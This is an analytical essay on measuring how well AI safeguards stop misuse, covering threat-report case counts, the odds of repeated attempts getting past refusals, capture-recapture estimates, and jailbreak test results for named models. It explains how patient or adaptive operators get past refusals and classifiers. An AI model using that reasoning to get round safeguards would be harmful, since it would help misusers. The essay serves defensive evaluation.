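Suppose a developer publishes 40 cases of successful misuse, meaning that the operator got useful help from the model. That number is the product of three others:

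published cases = successful misuses × share detected × share published

The share published is the proportion of detected cases that the developer chooses to write about. The numbers in this table are invented, and both rows result in a report with 40 cases.

| Attempts at misuse | Successful misuses | Share detected | Share published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
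| 400,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 10% | 40 |

Two developers could publish similar reports even if one's safeguards stopped 99% of 400,000 misuse attempts and the other's stopped 90% of 1,000. The first developer would have 4,000 successful misuses, compared with 100 for the second, despite having better safeguards, because it faced far more attempts. So even a developer that found and published every successful misuse would also have to count the failed attempts to calculate the share its safeguards stop.

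Trends are just as hard to interpret. If next year's report had 80 cases, operators might have succeeded twice as often, investigators might have become twice as good at finding them, or the company might have decided to write a longer report. A larger collection, such as the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, doesn't solve this because it is also a selection from an unknown total.

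Case counts also don't reliably show which kinds of misuse are more common. Anthropic's September 2026 report has ten surveillance cases and five biological ones, but surveillance wasn't necessarily twice as common. Anthropic runs a dedicated classifier for dangerous biology, so it may find a larger share of the biological cases.

### What does a 90% refusal rate mean for a patient operator?

A refusal rate is at least based on a known number of attempts, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. With 22 attempts, the chance rises to about 90%. Even if the model refuses 99% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer.

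Real attempts are not independent, partly because operators learn from refusals. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's written reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the techniques that had worked to launch a larger campaign. Anyone who judged that campaign by the trial failure rate would have expected nearly all of it to fail too, even though its techniques had been chosen because they worked.

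Dependence between attempts can also make repetition less useful. A classifier that recognises a topic will probably block the tenth version of a request as well as the first. In an extreme case, a model might always answer one request in ten and always refuse the rest. Its average refusal rate would still be 90%, but an operator who picked a request at random and tried it ten times would have only a 10% chance of an answer, compared with 65% if the attempts were independent. The developer may also ban the account before the tenth attempt.

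*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success. The method uses a few attempts per request to estimate how widely these chances vary, then predicts how many requests would succeed after many more attempts.

Some evidence suggests that the chances do vary widely, with some requests getting through almost immediately and others hardly ever. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated test of two Claude models, the attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two steps. If every step had an independent 10% chance of success, only about 29% of the attacks that succeeded within ten steps would do so that early. The 65% figure is therefore probably too high for an operator who keeps repeating one request, but it could be too low for one who learns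 from each refusal.

### How could two companies estimate what both have missed?

Two AI companies could estimate the total number of malicious operations by checking how many appear on both of their lists. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish they catch and checking how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose company A finds 40 operations, company B finds 30, and six are on both lists (these numbers are also invented). Company A has found six of company B's 30 operations, or 20%. If B's list is a fair sample of all operations, A has found about 20% of the total, which must then be about 200. The short form of the calculation is:

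first count × second count ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two companies have found 64 different operations between them, so about 136 remain hidden.

The calculation assumes that one company's finds don't influence the other's, but AI companies share tips. If A tells B about six more of its operations, B's list grows to 36 and the overlap to 12. The estimate drops to 40 × 36 ÷ 12 = 120, although the number of operations hasn't changed. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator would have this effect. The estimate would also be too low if both companies tended to find the conspicuous operations and miss the quiet ones.

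Other problems push the estimate up. Company A can't find an operator who uses only company B's models, so the overlap may be small even if both companies are good at detection. The companies could also miss matches, since they use different names for the same groups. Missing one match in the original example would raise the estimate from 200 to 240.

The companies could reduce these errors by giving their full lists to a neutral organisation and noting how each investigation began. That organisation could match the cases, leave out those that started with a tip, and limit the comparison to kinds of operation that either company could have found.

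### Why do Fable and Mythos hardly appear in the cases?

Anthropic says that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Mythos is its most capable class, and Fable is the version it sells widely, with stricter safeguards. Effective safeguards are the most obvious of several possible explanations.

One is that Fable was new. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so it was available for less than a third of the nine months that the threat report covers. Anthropic observed the fake dating apps in April, and four of its five biological cases date from May, so those operators couldn't have used Fable, whatever its safeguards.

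A rough calculation shows how much the short period matters. Suppose 40 cases were spread evenly over the nine months, and Fable would have attracted 5% of the misuse after its release if its safeguards had been no better than those of other models. We would expect about 0.6 Fable cases, with a 54% chance of finding none. If Fable had attracted 30% of the misuse, we would expect nearly four cases, with a less than 3% chance of finding none. The 5% and 30% shares are guesses, so the conclusion depends on how many people used Fable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes its adoption as relatively low, which makes the lack of cases less surprising.

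Price may have discouraged some operators, since developers usually charge more for their most capable models. But price would matter little to people who use stolen keys or fraudulent accounts.

Mythos is absent from the published cases because the public can't use it. Organisations have to apply for access, and Anthropic mentions the lack of public access when it reports seeing no distillation attempts against Mythos. The absence of cases may therefore be a success for access control, but it is little evidence of how well the model's refusals or filters work.

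Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable, though it is better placed to notice misuse there than on other models. It keeps all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Investigators can therefore review conversations they might never have seen on an Opus model. But the rule also gives operators who value secrecy another reason to avoid Fable.

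Fable's handling of blocked requests also complicates the count. When its classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Anthropic records such an exchange under the model that responded, an operator who began with Fable would be counted as an Opus user.

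The best evidence that Fable's safeguards made a difference comes from the Zhipu campaign. The same people tried several models for the same purpose and left Fable for models they considered less protected. This comparison is much closer to an experiment than the case count is, because low adoption, price and release date can't explain why people who had already chosen Fable left it.

But Zhipu wanted many good answers to use as training data. A safeguard that spoils many answers can defeat that plan, even if a hacker can still get the one answer they need. The Zhipu case makes it likely that stronger safeguards account for some of the gap between the model classes. But the gap itself is weak evidence, because a new and fairly little-used model would have few cases anyway.

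### Tests with a known number of attempts

Controlled tests provide the number that threat reports lack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had people attack four versions of its classifiers. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by finding jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that it gets past safeguards. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single jailbreak produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

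| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The system that begins with a probe has the lowest rate, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours, but a single vulnerability is a weak basis for a ranking. If its true rate were the same as that of the system with two filters in sequence, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. If its true rate were the same as that of the system with separate filters, the chance would still be about 12%. These calculations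 treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The rate also doesn't mean that a criminal has a one in 198,000 chance of success, because someone who finds a working method can use it again or sell it. The time needed to find a method may be a better measure of protection. The one vulnerability in the system with a probe took 30 hours to discover.

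Testers' skill also matters, because a large number of attempts can't make up for the absence of the most capable attackers. In 569,000 attempts, no tester in the paid programme found a method that got the system with two filters in sequence to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the safeguard-testing organisation FAR.AI, compared models from several companies in June and July 2026. They combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an expert, and tried them on requests about hacking and four groups of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive. An attack counted as universal if it got usable help with at least 75% of the requests in one of these five areas.

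| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

A model with a zero here could still be breakable. If 0.3% of possible random attacks were universal, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a separate check.

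Still, these results are a good reason not to rank companies by the failures they admit. Anthropic admits the most failures, but its models were among the hardest to break in this test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the easiest. The test isn't enough to rank the companies either, because it covers only weapons and hacking, and a model that reliably withholds information about nerve agents may still write surveillance software.

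Opus 4.8 did as well as Fable 5 in these tests, although operators misused Opus models and Anthropic found no misuse of Fable apart from the distillation case. Safeguards may therefore explain less of the difference in misuse than Anthropic suggests. But Timm and colleagues sent fixed messages through an ordinary chat interface, without agents or an attacker who adapted to the answers. Fable's extra protection against hacking might matter more in a long session with Claude Code.

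Even tests of the same model can give very different numbers. Timm and colleagues found no universal attack on Opus 4.8, but in the red-team study the model resisted only 89% of attacks from the most effective family. These results are compatible because the red-team study counted individual harmful answers. An attack that worked on one request in nine would raise the model's failure rate in that study but fall far short of the 75% needed to count as universal.

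The way answers are graded can also change the results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks succeeded 74% of the time on an undefended model and 3% of the time when a separate guard model checked the exchange. Most of the other defences made little difference. The AI model that graded the answers sometimes refused to grade them, and counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

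A model can also get a perfect score on a safety test and still be misused. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no violations in response to undisguised harmful requests. The same model helped the bird flu researcher, but mostly with clerical work rather than openly harmful requests like those in the test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues more generally that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety and a high one isn't evidence that anyone came to harm.

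### What data would allow a real estimate?

Developers could provide most of the missing numbers without naming victims or explaining how to get around a safeguard. The most useful would be:

- The number of attempts, including failures. Reviewers could estimate it from a random sample of all conversations, not just those that a classifier flagged. Misuse is rare, so the sample would have to include extra conversations with suspicious scores and correct for this afterwards. If one conversation in 100,000 were malicious, a simple sample of 100,000 would contain only about one.
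- The share of operations that investigators detect. Hired testers could run harmless imitations of real operations on the live service without telling the investigators, and count how many they found.
- The total number of confirmed cases, and the rule for choosing which to publish.
- The amount of traffic on each model, so that readers could compare the number of cases per million conversations on Fable and Opus.
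- Every operator's total number of requests, refusals and useful answers, across all linked accounts and sessions.
- The results of replaying past operators' requests against new safeguards. This would test the safeguards on real misuse, although a recorded request can't adapt after a refusal.

A count of blocked requests would be a poor measure of how often people attempt misuse. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, but says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is right and the two versions received similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks stopped people who posed no danger.

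With the right data, investigators could use confirmed cases to estimate how often safeguards fail. In an invented example, hired testers run 50 operations that imitate misuse, and the company's investigators find 30 of them, a detection rate of 60%. The investigators have also confirmed 120 real cases, of which the company published 40. The best estimate would then be 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 successful misuses. If sampling suggested 10,000 attempts, the safeguards would have failed about 2% of the time. A real estimate would depend heavily on how closely the imitations resembled actual misuse. Testers with two weeks and a handful of accounts would probably be easier to catch than an intelligence service.
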